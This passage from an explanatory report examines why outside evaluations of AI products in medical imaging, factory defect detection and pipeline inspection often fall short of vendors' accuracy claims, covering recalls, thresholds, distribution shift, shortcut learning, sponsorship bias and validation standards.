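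Other features of the later model may have made the association look too weak. Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems reported by users and manufacturers, such as people using a device in a way its maker did not expect. If poor testing causes such problems and they lead to recalls, adjusting for them hides part of the effect of poor testing. Their method also shrinks weak associations to avoid false findings, since there are only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 variables.

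Both studies are consistent with a real effect smaller than Lee and colleagues estimated. Neither can show that clinical validation prevents recalls, because a company that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful about everything else.

### What recalls can and cannot reveal about accuracy

Many recalls have nothing to do with how well the AI reads an image. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined the causes that manufacturers gave for 162 recalls of AI devices. Manufacturers attributed 46% to software, though the fault may not have been in the AI itself, and were still investigating another 23%. Most of the others involved the device's design or manufacture.

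The 109 diagnostic or measurement errors in the study by Lee and colleagues are more relevant here, but a faulty sensor can also cause a measurement error. The researchers counted one event for each combination of a recall number and a device, so a single fault could produce several events. The count therefore doesn't show that outsiders caught AI software making inaccurate diagnoses on 109 separate occasions.

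Software can also be inaccurate without its maker having any reason to recall it. The least sensitive chest X-ray product in the Sheffield test missed most of the visible lung cancers, but it was working as intended if its maker never promised higher sensitivity at that threshold. Recalls usually show that a product failed to do what it should, so they may not reveal an accuracy gap that exists only because the maker tested the product on easier patients.

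The number of recalls also depends on who is looking for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but had 91.8% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. But large companies also tend to have more customers who might notice a fault and more staff to handle complaints.

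The number of customers alone could greatly affect whether a company learns of a fault. Suppose each hospital using a faulty product has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting the fault in a given year. A company with ten customers would have about a 10% chance of hearing about it that year, and a company with 300 would have about a 95% chance. Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether a company was public, but not for how many hospitals used each device.

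Manufacturers had not recalled the other 890 devices, or 93.7% of the total. The lack of recalls is reassuring mainly about faults that users can easily see, such as crashes. Ren and colleagues searched American reports of device problems and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826 of their 903 devices. Those devices may have worked well, had few users, or made errors that nobody noticed.

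When the FDA refused Harrison.ai's request, it gave a reason to take the last possibility seriously. The petition had said radiologists readily detect changes that could affect the safety or effectiveness of such software. The agency replied that often nobody knows the patient's true condition when the software gives its answer. With a screening mammogram, for instance, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether an alarm was correct. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons for keeping premarket review.

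Abulibdeh and colleagues add that the FDA also monitors devices in ways that are not public, so a lack of published evidence does not prove that oversight is poor.

### Software that changes after clearance

Even a thorough review covers only the version the manufacturer submitted. Manufacturers can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the software and how they will be tested. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new 510(k) application. The FDA recommended such plans to Harrison.ai as an alternative to an exemption.

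Radiologists at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center tested a software update made under such a plan. The software estimates the amount of calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease, from CT scans taken to screen for lung cancer. The vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 across the hospital system and promised "enhanced diagnostic performance" and better detection of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. The radiologists noticed that the scores had shifted, so they ran both versions on scans of 110 patients from November 2025.

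*Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* (Carey) reports results from the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America on two versions of a vendor's AI software for calcium scoring. The new version found eight of ten known stents and the old one found none, so the vendor's claim about stents was correct. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score was 36% lower with the new version, at 288.5 compared with 452.7. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate risk category to minimal, and one moved from severe to minimal.

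Syed Muhammad Awais Bukhari, who presented the work, said that the new version underestimated calcium. The comparison can't establish that, because it was with the old version, which may have overestimated calcium, and not with an independent measurement. The radiologists preferred the old version's results in most cases, but Bukhari described that preference as subjective. Two versions that differ by 36% on the same scans can't both be accurate, and a doctor could have given a patient different advice depending on whether the scan was analyzed before or after the update. The hospital stopped relying on the new version, but it could not switch back automatically and had to work with the vendor on what to do next.

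The United States is still developing its rules on monitoring. Manufacturers must report certain problems to the FDA, and doctors can report them voluntarily. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next twelve months. The final version will generally not bind companies except where it cites a legal requirement.

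The agency is also working out how to regulate devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images and can give different answers to the same question. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for views on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. The FDA plans to draft guidance within the next year.

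European vendors already have to monitor how their products perform in use, but they don't have to publish what they find. Ward reports in *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* that Antonissen and colleagues encouraged vendors to share these findings. Sharing them would take little extra work, since vendors must collect the data anyway, but a vendor with poor results would have a reason to refuse.

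Dai has suggested a five-year limit for his team's idea of clearances that lapse. The FDA could revoke a clearance if, by then, the device still had no public clinical data, no validation after sale and no other proof that it works in practice. Companies would have a commercial reason to run the studies they now skip. But a check after five years could come too late for an update like the one in Cleveland, so hospitals would still need to compare each new version with the old one.

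## Defect detection in factories and pipelines

Pipeline operators routinely dig up pipe and measure the corrosion because American rules require them to check the inspection company's results. For factories, the best-known evidence comes from researchers who compare methods on shared collections of photographs.

### Learning what a good part looks like

Factories produce few defective parts, and the next defect may look unlike any earlier one. In visual anomaly detection, developers therefore train software only on pictures of good parts, and it flags whatever differs from them. One method, PatchCore, uses a neural network already trained on everyday images to convert small patches of each training picture into lists of numbers, and stores them. It scores each patch of a new picture by how much it differs from the most similar stored patch, and rejects the part if a score passes a threshold.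 This approach detects scratches better than missing components, because the gap where a screw should be may look normal.

The usual test of defect-detection methods is MVTec AD, a collection of photographs from 2019. Its makers damaged real objects by hand in a laboratory. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 the best methods had an AUC above 99.9 out of 100 on MVTec AD. Scores that high made it hard to use the collection to tell good methods apart.

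### Harder pictures and real production lines

Baitieva and colleagues, of Intel and the car parts maker Valeo, tested eight methods on eight other collections. The table shows four of the methods on two collections from real production. BTAD covers three products, and VAD covers one part with more than 20 kinds of defect, whereas most other recent collections have four or five. The last column gives the share of good parts that a method passes when its threshold is set to let through only 2% of the bad ones.

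| Method | AUC on BTAD | AUC on VAD | Good parts passed on VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 95.5 | 88.0 | 16.5% |
| RD4AD | 94.3 | 84.7 | 20.1% |
| GLASS | 90.9 | 79.2 | 10.3% |
| SimpleNet | 89.7 | 69.7 | 5.3% |

With SimpleNet, inspectors would have to recheck about 947 of every 1,000 good parts, so the software would save them almost no work. With PatchCore, which has a respectable AUC of 88, they would still have to recheck 835. GLASS and SimpleNet do extremely well on MVTec AD, but on VAD both did worse than the older PatchCore and RD4AD.

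Part of SimpleNet's drop comes from how the researchers trained it. Earlier papers had often stopped training at whichever round scored best on the test images. A factory cannot do this because the parts it will inspect haven't been made yet. Baitieva and colleagues instead trained for a fixed number of rounds. When they used a separate set of labelled images to choose the stopping point, SimpleNet's AUC on VAD rose from 68.4 to 82.5. A factory with enough labelled defects could therefore get much better results from SimpleNet than the table suggests, though still far worse than a buyer would expect from its MVTec AD score.

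Detectors also become less accurate when image conditions change. Adding blur, noise, shadows and other disturbances to images from three collections reduced PatchCore's average AUC from 91.6 to 74.4 and RD4AD's from 90.7 to 48.6, no better than guessing. Those disturbances were artificial and may have been harsher than normal factory conditions. On photographs of aircraft engine blades with real changes in lighting, background and camera angle, PatchCore lost less than two points, but GLASS lost 17.

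MVTec, the German machine vision company that made the original collection, has since released a harder one, MVTec AD 2. It has more than 8,000 images from eight inspection tasks, and the test images may have lighting not found in the training images. MVTec keeps the correct answers for part of the test set private and scores submissions on its own server, so researchers can't tune a method directly to them. The licence forbids commercial use, which may discourage companies from publishing their products' scores.

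With a general-purpose AI model, a factory engineer could describe a defect in words instead of training software for each product. Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Bosch tested this approach with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?* (2025). They used MVTec AD pictures of surfaces such as carpet and wood, and ultrasonic scans of packaged electronics from Bosch's field. They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that were correct, and gives more weight to finding defects. A perfect score is 1.

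Gemini scored 0.99 on the MVTec AD pictures and 0.37 on the scans. Only 32 of the 263 scans showed a defect, but a program that flagged every scan would have scored higher than Gemini, at 0.41. A longer prompt, written with help from the engineers who ran the process, lowered Gemini's score to 0.31. Four other combinations of models, which try to outline the defect, scored 0.00 for overlap with the real defects on the scans, though the same software outlined cats in pet photographs well.

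A classifier that the researchers trained on such scans scored 0.82, so the defects were detectable. Baeuerle and colleagues think the likely cause is that grey ultrasonic scans look very different from the pictures used to train general-purpose models. Google has since released newer models, which may do better.

These results show that a score on a popular benchmark can be a poor guide to performance in a factory. But they concern research methods and general-purpose models. None of them compares a factory inspection product's measured accuracy with the accuracy its maker advertises, so they don't show how far such claims can be trusted. A manufacturer can check the claim for one product before buying it by testing the system on parts already sorted into good and defective.

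### How pipeline operators test a claim

In 1997 an inspection company's analyst, reading ultrasonic data from an oil pipeline in Maryland, mistook a buckle in the pipe for a T-shaped fitting. The buckle failed in April 2000, and about 140,400 gallons of fuel oil escaped into wetlands, a creek and the Patuxent River. The response and clean-up cost about $71 million, according to *The Third Edition of API Standard 1163, In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (Cuervo and McQueen, 2022). Five years after the spill, the American Petroleum Institute (API), an oil and gas industry body, published the first edition of Standard 1163, on inspecting pipes from the inside.

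US rules require operators of both gas and hazardous liquid pipelines to follow API 1163, according to Irth Solutions' *Validating ILI Performance with API 1163 and PRCI Research in CIM*. In March 2025 the rules still referred to the second edition, although a stricter third edition had come out in 2021. The third edition, API's *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (2021), requires inspection companies to make "clear, uniform, and verifiable statements" about performance and gives operators the "ultimate responsibility" for confirming the results.

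An inspection company makes two main claims about corrosion. One is a detection probability, for example that its tool finds 90% of extended areas of corrosion that go at least 10% of the way through the pipe wall. The other is a sizing tolerance, typically that the reported depth is off by no more than 10% of the wall's thickness 80% of the time. If the wall is 10 mm thick and the tool reports a depth of 3 mm, the true depth should usually be between 2 and 4 mm.

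The standard has three levels of checking. At level 1 the operator takes the company's figures as given, which is allowed when the risk is low or there are too few damaged spots to measure. Level 2 tests the claim, and level 3 estimates the tool's real tolerance.

Suppose an operator at level 2 digs up some pipe, measures 20 corroded spots and finds that the tool's depth reading was within tolerance for 11 of them, or 55%. Because a small sample can mislead, the operator calculates a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. At 95% confidence, the range is 32% to 77%. The claimed 80% is above that range, so the operator rejects the claim. With 12 spots within tolerance, the range would be 36% to 81%, and the operator would not reject the claim.

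A claim can pass this test because it is true or because the operator took too few measurements. The last column of the table below shows how often the test would catch a tool that is within tolerance only 65% of the time.

| Spots measured | Reject the 80% claim if this many or fewer are within tolerance | Chance of catching a 65% tool |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the minimum for level 2) | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 11 | 24% |
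| 100 | 71 | 91% |

The calculation assumes that each measurement adds new information. Neighbouring pits on one length of pipe may have the same cause and shape, so 100 measurements from that length can provide much less information than 100 from different places.

Digging is also a better test of a tool's size estimates than of its ability to detect damage, since operators seldom dig where the tool reported none. Cuervo and McQueen report that more than 30% of the American pipelines that spilled between 2010 and 2020 had at least one inspection that collected data at the point of failure. Some of those tools may have reported the damage correctly, and some of the damage may have developed after the inspection. But a past inspection didn't guarantee that the operator would find and repair a dangerous fault in time.

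### How often the claims hold up

Irth Solutions' *API 1163 3rd Edition* reports that only one of 21 pipeline inspection companies met the usual specification of 10% tolerance and 80% certainty. The figure is Irth's own, and Irth benefits when operators worry about inspection accuracy because it sells software that runs accuracy tests. The pipeline industry's research council, PRCI, has published guidelines and a spreadsheet for running the same tests.

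Irth Solutions' *State of Integrity at PPIM 2025* (2025) describes 81,497 spots of metal loss, mostly external corrosion, for which operators had recorded both the depth reported by the inspection tool and the depth measured in the field. The two depths differed by no more than 20% of wall thickness, twice the usual tolerance, in 96.1% of cases for the best company and 54.5% for the worst. If a tool just meets the usual specification and its errors follow a bell curve, about 99% of its depths should be that close.

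The count of one passing company in 21 probably makes today's market look worse than it is. The measurements go back to 2003, and most came from standard-resolution magnetic tools. A company that was within tolerance 79% of the time would also count as a failure. However, Irth Solutions has named PII, which no longer exists, as the top performer in its data, so the one company that passed may not be available to hire. The 2025 preview identifies companies only by letter, so like the anonymous X-ray results from Sheffield, it doesn't help in choosing one.

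A smaller study applied the standard's test to individual inspections. Tom Bubenik, who helped write the first edition of API 1163 and edit the third, discussed it in *Statistically Speaking... We Have a Problem*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Pipeline Things. He took 100 inspections for which operators had later dug up pipe and measured corrosion. Thirteen had too few measurements, 40 failed outright, roughly 20 to 25 passed, and the rest fell in between. Bubenik thought 10 to 15 of the inspections might have passed with more measurements.

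Of the 87 inspections with enough data, 40 (46%) failed. If every tool had been exactly as good as its maker claimed, a test at 95% confidence would have failed about two inspections by chance. The sample was not random, though. The inspections came from files that the consultancy DNV had analysed for other reasons, and Bubenik accepted that clients may have brought it their harder cases. He attributed the failures to companies setting their specifications under idealised conditions, so that the figures describe what a tool does "on a good day".

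Under the third edition, the operator should reject an inspection that fails outright. Bubenik considers that wasteful, because many tools that miss a 10% tolerance would meet one of 12% or 15%, and the operator could still use the results with a wider margin. A wider margin costs money because it leads to more digs. An operator that digs wherever corrosion might reach half the wall's thickness would dig at reported depths of 40% and above with a 10% margin, and at 35% and above with a 15% margin.

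Accurate depth estimates will matter more if regulators let operators rely more on inspection tools. The Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (July 2026) argues that tools now detect more anomalies with greater certainty, and that generic depth limits have forced costly repairs to pipe in good condition. However, better detection does not show that the tools estimate the depth of corrosion accurately.

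### Errors in the field measurements

Inspection companies reply that the people who measure defects in the trench make errors too. Tom Oldfield of the inspection company ROSEN argued in the magazine *World Pipelines* in 2023 that an operator who treats field measurements as exact may wrongly conclude that a tool is out of specification. API 1163's remedy is to combine the two tolerances. Independent errors add as squares, so a tool tolerance of 10% and a field tolerance of 1% combine to √(10² + 1²), or 10.05%. If the field tolerance is also 10%, the combined figure is 14.1%.

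The correction is therefore tiny for corrosion, because Oldfield himself writes that the errors of pit gauges and laser scanners are about a tenth of the tool's. Irth and Bubenik both studied corrosion, so field errors probably explain little of the shortfall they found. The trend also fits poorly with the vendors' reply. Laser scanners have been replacing hand-held gauges, which should have made accurate tools look better, but Irth found that measured performance fell between 2020 and 2024. Irth suggests that the more precise scans may be revealing discrepancies that the gauges missed, or that operators may now be digging up corrosion with more awkward shapes.

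The reply is much stronger for cracks, which technicians usually have to measure indirectly. *Crack Detection and Management* (Potts, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2019) reports that one operator's field measurements overstated crack depth 73% of the time, compared with more exact measurements of the same cracks. A tool that reported the true depth would have seemed to understate it. Dents raise a different problem because they can change shape when a crew uncovers the pipe. *Investigate Fundamentals and Performance Improvements of Current In-Line Inspection Technologies* (McNealy, Gao and colleagues, 2008) found that tools agreed better with direct measurements when testers pulled them through prepared pipe than when operators dug up pipe in the field. The field measurements may have been worse, or prepared pipe may be easier to inspect.

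Too generous an allowance for field errors, however, makes it easier for a poor tool to pass. Oldfield proposes testing technicians on artificial defects of known size, and installing pipe sections with such defects in the line so that the tool passes over them during a real inspection. The operator could then check both the tool and the technician against a known depth, although Oldfield doubts that artificial defects will ever fully reproduce natural ones.

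## Why outside results differ from vendors' figures

Makers of medical imaging and face recognition software have innocent explanations for why their products score lower in outside tests, and many of these are sound. A different threshold, a new machine or a stricter definition of disease can each lower measured sensitivity by 15 points or more, even if nobody has misreported anything. But the vendor usually chooses the threshold, the definition and the test patients behind its own figure, so it can also choose them to make its product look good.

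### A different threshold or a weaker system

Suppose a vendor's software found 95% of cases in the company's own test but 80% in tests at each of two hospitals. Suppose also that each test had 100 patients with the disease and 900 without it, and that the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
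| Vendor | 95% | 75% | 0.95 | 95 | 225 |
| Hospital A | 80% | 93% | 0.95 | 80 | 63 |
| Hospital B | 80% | 75% | 0.86 | 80 | 225 |

At Hospital A, the software separates sick from healthy patients as well as it did for the vendor, and only the threshold is stricter. Lowering the threshold would restore the 95% sensitivity, along with the 225 false alarms. At Hospital B, the software is worse at telling the two groups apart than it was for the vendor. The hospital would have to accept about 495 false alarms to find 95% of cases.

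An outsider can't tell the two hospitals apart by sensitivity alone. Specificity helps, but a small rise in it doesn't show that the threshold alone lowered sensitivity. If a hospital measured 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, the AUC would be about 0.88, so the threshold would be stricter and the software would also be worse. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs the software's score for each patient, each patient's true condition, and the threshold and AUC from the vendor's test. If a product gives only a yes or no, the outsider can't calculate the AUC without making assumptions about the hidden scores.

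Under the same bell-curve assumption, the developer's figures for the Mississauga X-ray software correspond to an AUC of about 0.99 and the hospital's to about 0.88, so that product resembles Hospital B. Users can also create a gap like Hospital A's by changing the threshold. British police chiefs did this when they ordered a stricter threshold for face searches, a decision they later reversed.

### The same threshold on another machine

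Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on, can change the effect of a threshold even when the threshold stays the same. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The researchers first applied one threshold to all three types of mammography machine, then chose the best threshold for each type.

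| Machine | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Specificity, shared threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Specificity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% | 76.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| GE | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Philips | 65.7% | 95.4% | 77.1% | 92.0% |

The median score was 3 on Philips images and 10 on Siemens images, so many fewer Philips images reached the shared threshold of 23. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The cancers on the Philips images were visible to radiologists, who had found 94.3% of them.

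At the shared threshold, the Siemens and Philips results both fit an AUC of about 0.93 under the bell-curve assumption. The software may therefore have ranked the Philips images nearly as well as the Siemens ones but given them lower scores. But with only 35 cancers in the Philips group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in ranking. Blum and colleagues also chose each machine's threshold using the same women they tested it on, which makes the figures in the last two columns look better than they should. Even so, they considered the results on one machine so poor that a clinic might have to stop using the software with it.

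A Swedish study, *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025), separates the possible causes more cleanly by changing one feature of the group at a time. It set the thresholds of three AI systems on one group of women and applied them to another. With thresholds set on GE images, the systems detected 11% to 33% more cancers on Philips images, but their false positive rate rose by 63% to 442%. With thresholds set on Philips images, they detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images.

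All three Swedish systems separated cancers from healthy breasts better on Philips images than on GE images, whereas the Swiss software did poorly on Philips images. A hospital therefore can't rely on a general list of machines that work well with AI, and has to test its own combination of machine and software. Knowing the brand may not be enough. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) surveyed British machines because differences in how they acquire and process images may also affect the software.

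### Shortcuts and leaked test images

In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies the disease in its training data but is not part of the disease. In the classic demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

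Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a program that ignored the lungs and ranked patients only by hospital would have had an AUC of 0.861. The hospital was also easy to identify from the images. A second model that the researchers trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals.

The model detected pneumonia about as well in Indiana as it had at Mount Sinai and NIH, and the figure of 0.931 had overstated its ability. When the researchers tested it on Mount Sinai patients alone, where recognising the hospital is no help, its AUC was 0.805. On NIH patients alone it was 0.733. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the comparison is rough.

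To test this mechanism directly, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on test patients from the two hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the model did better on patients from those two hospitals but not in Indiana.

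Developers repeated the mistake during the pandemic. *Why Retrospective Performance Does Not Ensure Clinical Utility* (2026), a review of radiology AI, describes work by DeGrave and colleagues on models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays but relied on clues to where the images came from. A developer can catch such shortcuts by reporting results for each hospital separately, but shortcuts within a hospital need other checks. Sanayei and colleagues included 40 X-rays of collapsed lungs in their test set, half with a chest tube and half without, because software may learn to recognise the tube, which doctors insert as treatment, instead of the collapse.

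Overlap between training and test data also inflates the developer's own result. An MRI scan of the brain consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look alike. If a developer shuffles the slices before dividing them into training and test sets, nearly every patient in the test set will also be in the training set, and the software can do well by recognising brains it has already seen. According to the same review, Yagis and colleagues found that splitting scans this way greatly overstated a model's performance. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

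### What counts as a true case

Schurz and colleagues calculated what share of cancers the original Swedish radiologists had caught, using the same mammograms and decisions each time but four definitions of a true case. The radiologists had caught 93% of cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram, 73% of those diagnosed within 24 months, 54% within 36 months, and 33% within 48 months.

The definition also affects how AI systems compare with radiologists. With a one-year limit, the radiologists outperformed all three AI systems, partly because many of the cancers they had missed had not yet been diagnosed. With a three-year limit, the radiologists and the AI systems performed about equally well. A company that wanted its product to compare better with radiologists could choose the longer period and defend the choice on scientific grounds.

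Chest X-rays raise a similar problem when testers use CT scans to decide who has an abnormality. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (2021) scored one algorithm three ways on the same people. Its AUC was 0.77 when every abnormality on CT counted, 0.84 when only those visible on the X-ray did, and 0.87 when only clearly visible ones did. Buyers need the first figure to know how many sick patients the software will miss, and the second to compare it with a radiologist.

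Larger drops often have several causes. In *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia* (2024), Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues trained a model on public collections of X-rays, with labels taken from radiologists' routine reports. Its AUC was 0.985 on held-out images from those collections, but about 0.74 on 430 patients in Switzerland and France, whose diagnoses an expert panel had made using CT scans, laboratory results and the later course of the illness. The researchers strongly emphasized the stricter diagnosis, but the hospitals were also different, and the new patients had all come in with suspected pneumonia. Specialist radiologists scored only 0.72 to 0.78 on the same X-rays, so the model did about as well as they did.

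The labels used in independent tests can also be wrong. In *Doctor's Orders* (2024), a study of commercial chest X-ray software, the first readers disagreed on 203 of 477 patients, whose X-rays then needed a second, joint reading. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) tested software for blood clots in the lungs on 5,042 scans at a London hospital trust. Radiologists checked the roughly 93 scans that the software had flagged and 107 that it had not, and the researchers assumed that the other 4,842 showed no clots. Even if all 107 had been clear, as many as 3% of the unchecked scans, or more than 130 patients, could have had a clot that the software missed. A high sensitivity calculated this way is therefore weak evidence that the software misses few clots.

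### Easy cases in the test set

Fracture-detection software shows how much measured accuracy depends on the mix of patients. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) pooled the published tests of products on sale. The software found 95% of hand and wrist fractures but only 66% of rib fractures. At those rates, a vendor whose test set was 90% wrist fractures and 10% rib fractures would report a sensitivity of 92%. A hospital with equal numbers of wrist and rib fractures would measure about 80%.

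At Mississauga, the software missed about half of the difficult findings Sanayei and colleagues had selected, compared with a quarter of ordinary ones. Three models the researchers had trained on public data also did worse on the difficult images, which suggests that the cases themselves were hard. All four models missed an obvious case of air trapped in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency.

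The choice of healthy people also affects measured accuracy. When Schurz and colleagues combined cancer cases imaged on Philips machines with healthy women imaged on GE machines, the AI systems' AUC rose, and it fell when the machines were swapped. A company that collects its cancer cases from a specialist hospital and its healthy patients from a screening clinic could produce the same effect by accident.

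### Do vendor ties improve the figures?

A company that runs several tests and publishes only the best result can overstate its product's accuracy even if that result is correct, as the earlier example of five hospitals showed. Developers of frontier AI models have a similar choice when they decide which benchmarks to report. Most evidence on how much such choices matter comes from medicines and other medical devices.

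Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have results that favoured the product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. If 60% of independent studies favoured a product, for example, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were no worse on standard checks of method, and better at blinding (concealing who received which treatment), so even a careful reader of the methods section may not notice the bias.

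*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those funded by industry and others. Companies may also be good at choosing products that will succeed, since they have little reason to pay for a large trial of one they expect to fail.

There is much less evidence about sponsorship bias in accuracy studies of diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test* (2026), a review of a test that distinguishes bacterial from viral infections, describes this evidence as limited. Two reviews of imaging AI compare studies with and without vendor ties. Luo and Wang's *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) covered 14 studies of software that detects macular degeneration, an eye disease. Husarek and colleagues compared studies of fracture-detection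 products by source of funding.

| Software | Vendor ties | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture detection (Husarek and colleagues) | Industry funding (4 studies) | 94% | 86% |
| Fracture detection | No industry funding (11 studies) | 89% | 90% |
| Macular degeneration (Luo and Wang) | Vendor involved | 93% | 96% |
| Macular degeneration | Vendor not involved | 89% | 88% |

The industry-funded fracture studies reported higher sensitivity but lower specificity than the others, roughly the pattern a lower threshold would produce. On the bell-curve assumption, both rows correspond to an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97. Some of the difference may also come from how the studies determined who had a fracture. The two that used CT measured the lowest sensitivities, 42% and 72%, and neither had industry funding.

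The eye disease studies look more like favouritism, because sensitivity and specificity were both higher when a vendor was involved. But chance could explain the differences (p = 0.21 for sensitivity and 0.07 for specificity), and a finished commercial product may be better than a university prototype. Together, the two reviews suggest that vendor ties add at most four or five points of sensitivity, and possibly none. They cover only published studies, so they can't measure the effect of companies leaving tests unpublished.

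Buyers often can't tell how a vendor chose its test. In *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, Allegretto reports that vendors have disclosed key details of their clinical studies for few of the imaging algorithms cleared by the FDA. These details include who the patients were and which machines took the images.

Some vendors make claims without adequate measurements to support them, as the FTC alleged IntelliVision did with its claim of "zero bias". A few enforcement cases can't show how common this is. But it is the easiest cause of a discrepancy to detect if someone outside the company can run the product on the vendor's test images and compare the results with the claim.

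### How staff use the output

Doctors overrule some of the software's findings. Husarek and colleagues found seven studies that had tested both the software alone and clinicians using it. The software alone detected 83% of fractures with a specificity of 91%. Clinicians using it detected 80% with a specificity of 95%, and clinicians without it detected 67% with a specificity of 96%. The clinicians using the software had ignored some of its correct alarms and many of its false ones. A hospital that audited its doctors' reports would therefore get different figures from the vendor's even if the software worked as advertised.

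*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) reports a similar gain for cancer. Clinicians' pooled sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% when they used AI, but the overall improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Doctors can also repeat software's mistakes. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction, their accuracy still fell by about nine points. With ordinary predictions and explanations, it rose by more than four points. If software is less accurate at a new hospital, doctors there may therefore become less accurate too, rather than catch its errors.

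### Which causes need an outsider

| Cause | What an honest developer can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of training and test data | Keep each patient's images on one side of the split | Nothing |
| Different threshold | Publish the threshold, both error rates and the AUC | Scores from the buyer's machines |
| Different reference labels | State the definition and report results under a second one | CT scans or years of follow-up |
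| Easy cases | Report results by type and difficulty | Unselected patients from elsewhere |
| Shortcut learning | Report each hospital separately | Images from hospitals not used in training |
| Distribution shift | List the machines and patients tested | Images from the place of use |
| Use by staff | Test doctors with and without the software | A trial in ordinary work |
| Selective publication | Register every test before running it | Someone who can check that the list is complete |
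| False statements | Tell the truth | Someone who can rerun the test |

An honest developer can remove data overlap without help, and can prevent most confusion over thresholds and labels by publishing the details. To address shortcuts, distribution shift, easy cases and staff use, it needs data from other places, which it could collect and analyse itself. However, a sales department has little reason to look for the hospital where its product does worst. A company can't settle doubts about selective publication or false statements by making further statements, because the doubts are about its own honesty.

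*Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* (Navarro-Ballester, 2026) attributes the drops on outside data largely to differences in patients, scanners and procedures, which is close to the conditions view. It doesn't measure how much each contributes. The experiments above partly support this explanation, since changing the machine or the definition moved sensitivity by 20 points or more, far more than any measured effect of vendor ties. But the experiments don't show how often such large effects occur in the claims vendors actually make.

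### A study that would separate the causes

To find out how much each cause contributes, an independent team would need a sample of commercial products and would have to change one condition at a time:

1. Run the version on sale on the vendor's own test images. If the result differs from the published figure, the cause is a false statement, a mistake or a change of version.
2. Compare the published figure with every other test the vendor has run, to measure selective publication.
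3. Test new patients from the same hospitals, chosen and labelled in the same way, to reveal overlap with the training data.
4. Relabel those patients using a stricter definition.
5. Replace the selected patients with consecutive ones, to measure the effect of easy cases.
6. Move to new hospitals and machines. Comparing the AUC within each hospital with the AUC for all of them together would help to separate shortcuts from distribution shift.
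7. Apply the threshold that buyers use, and then let their staff work with the output.

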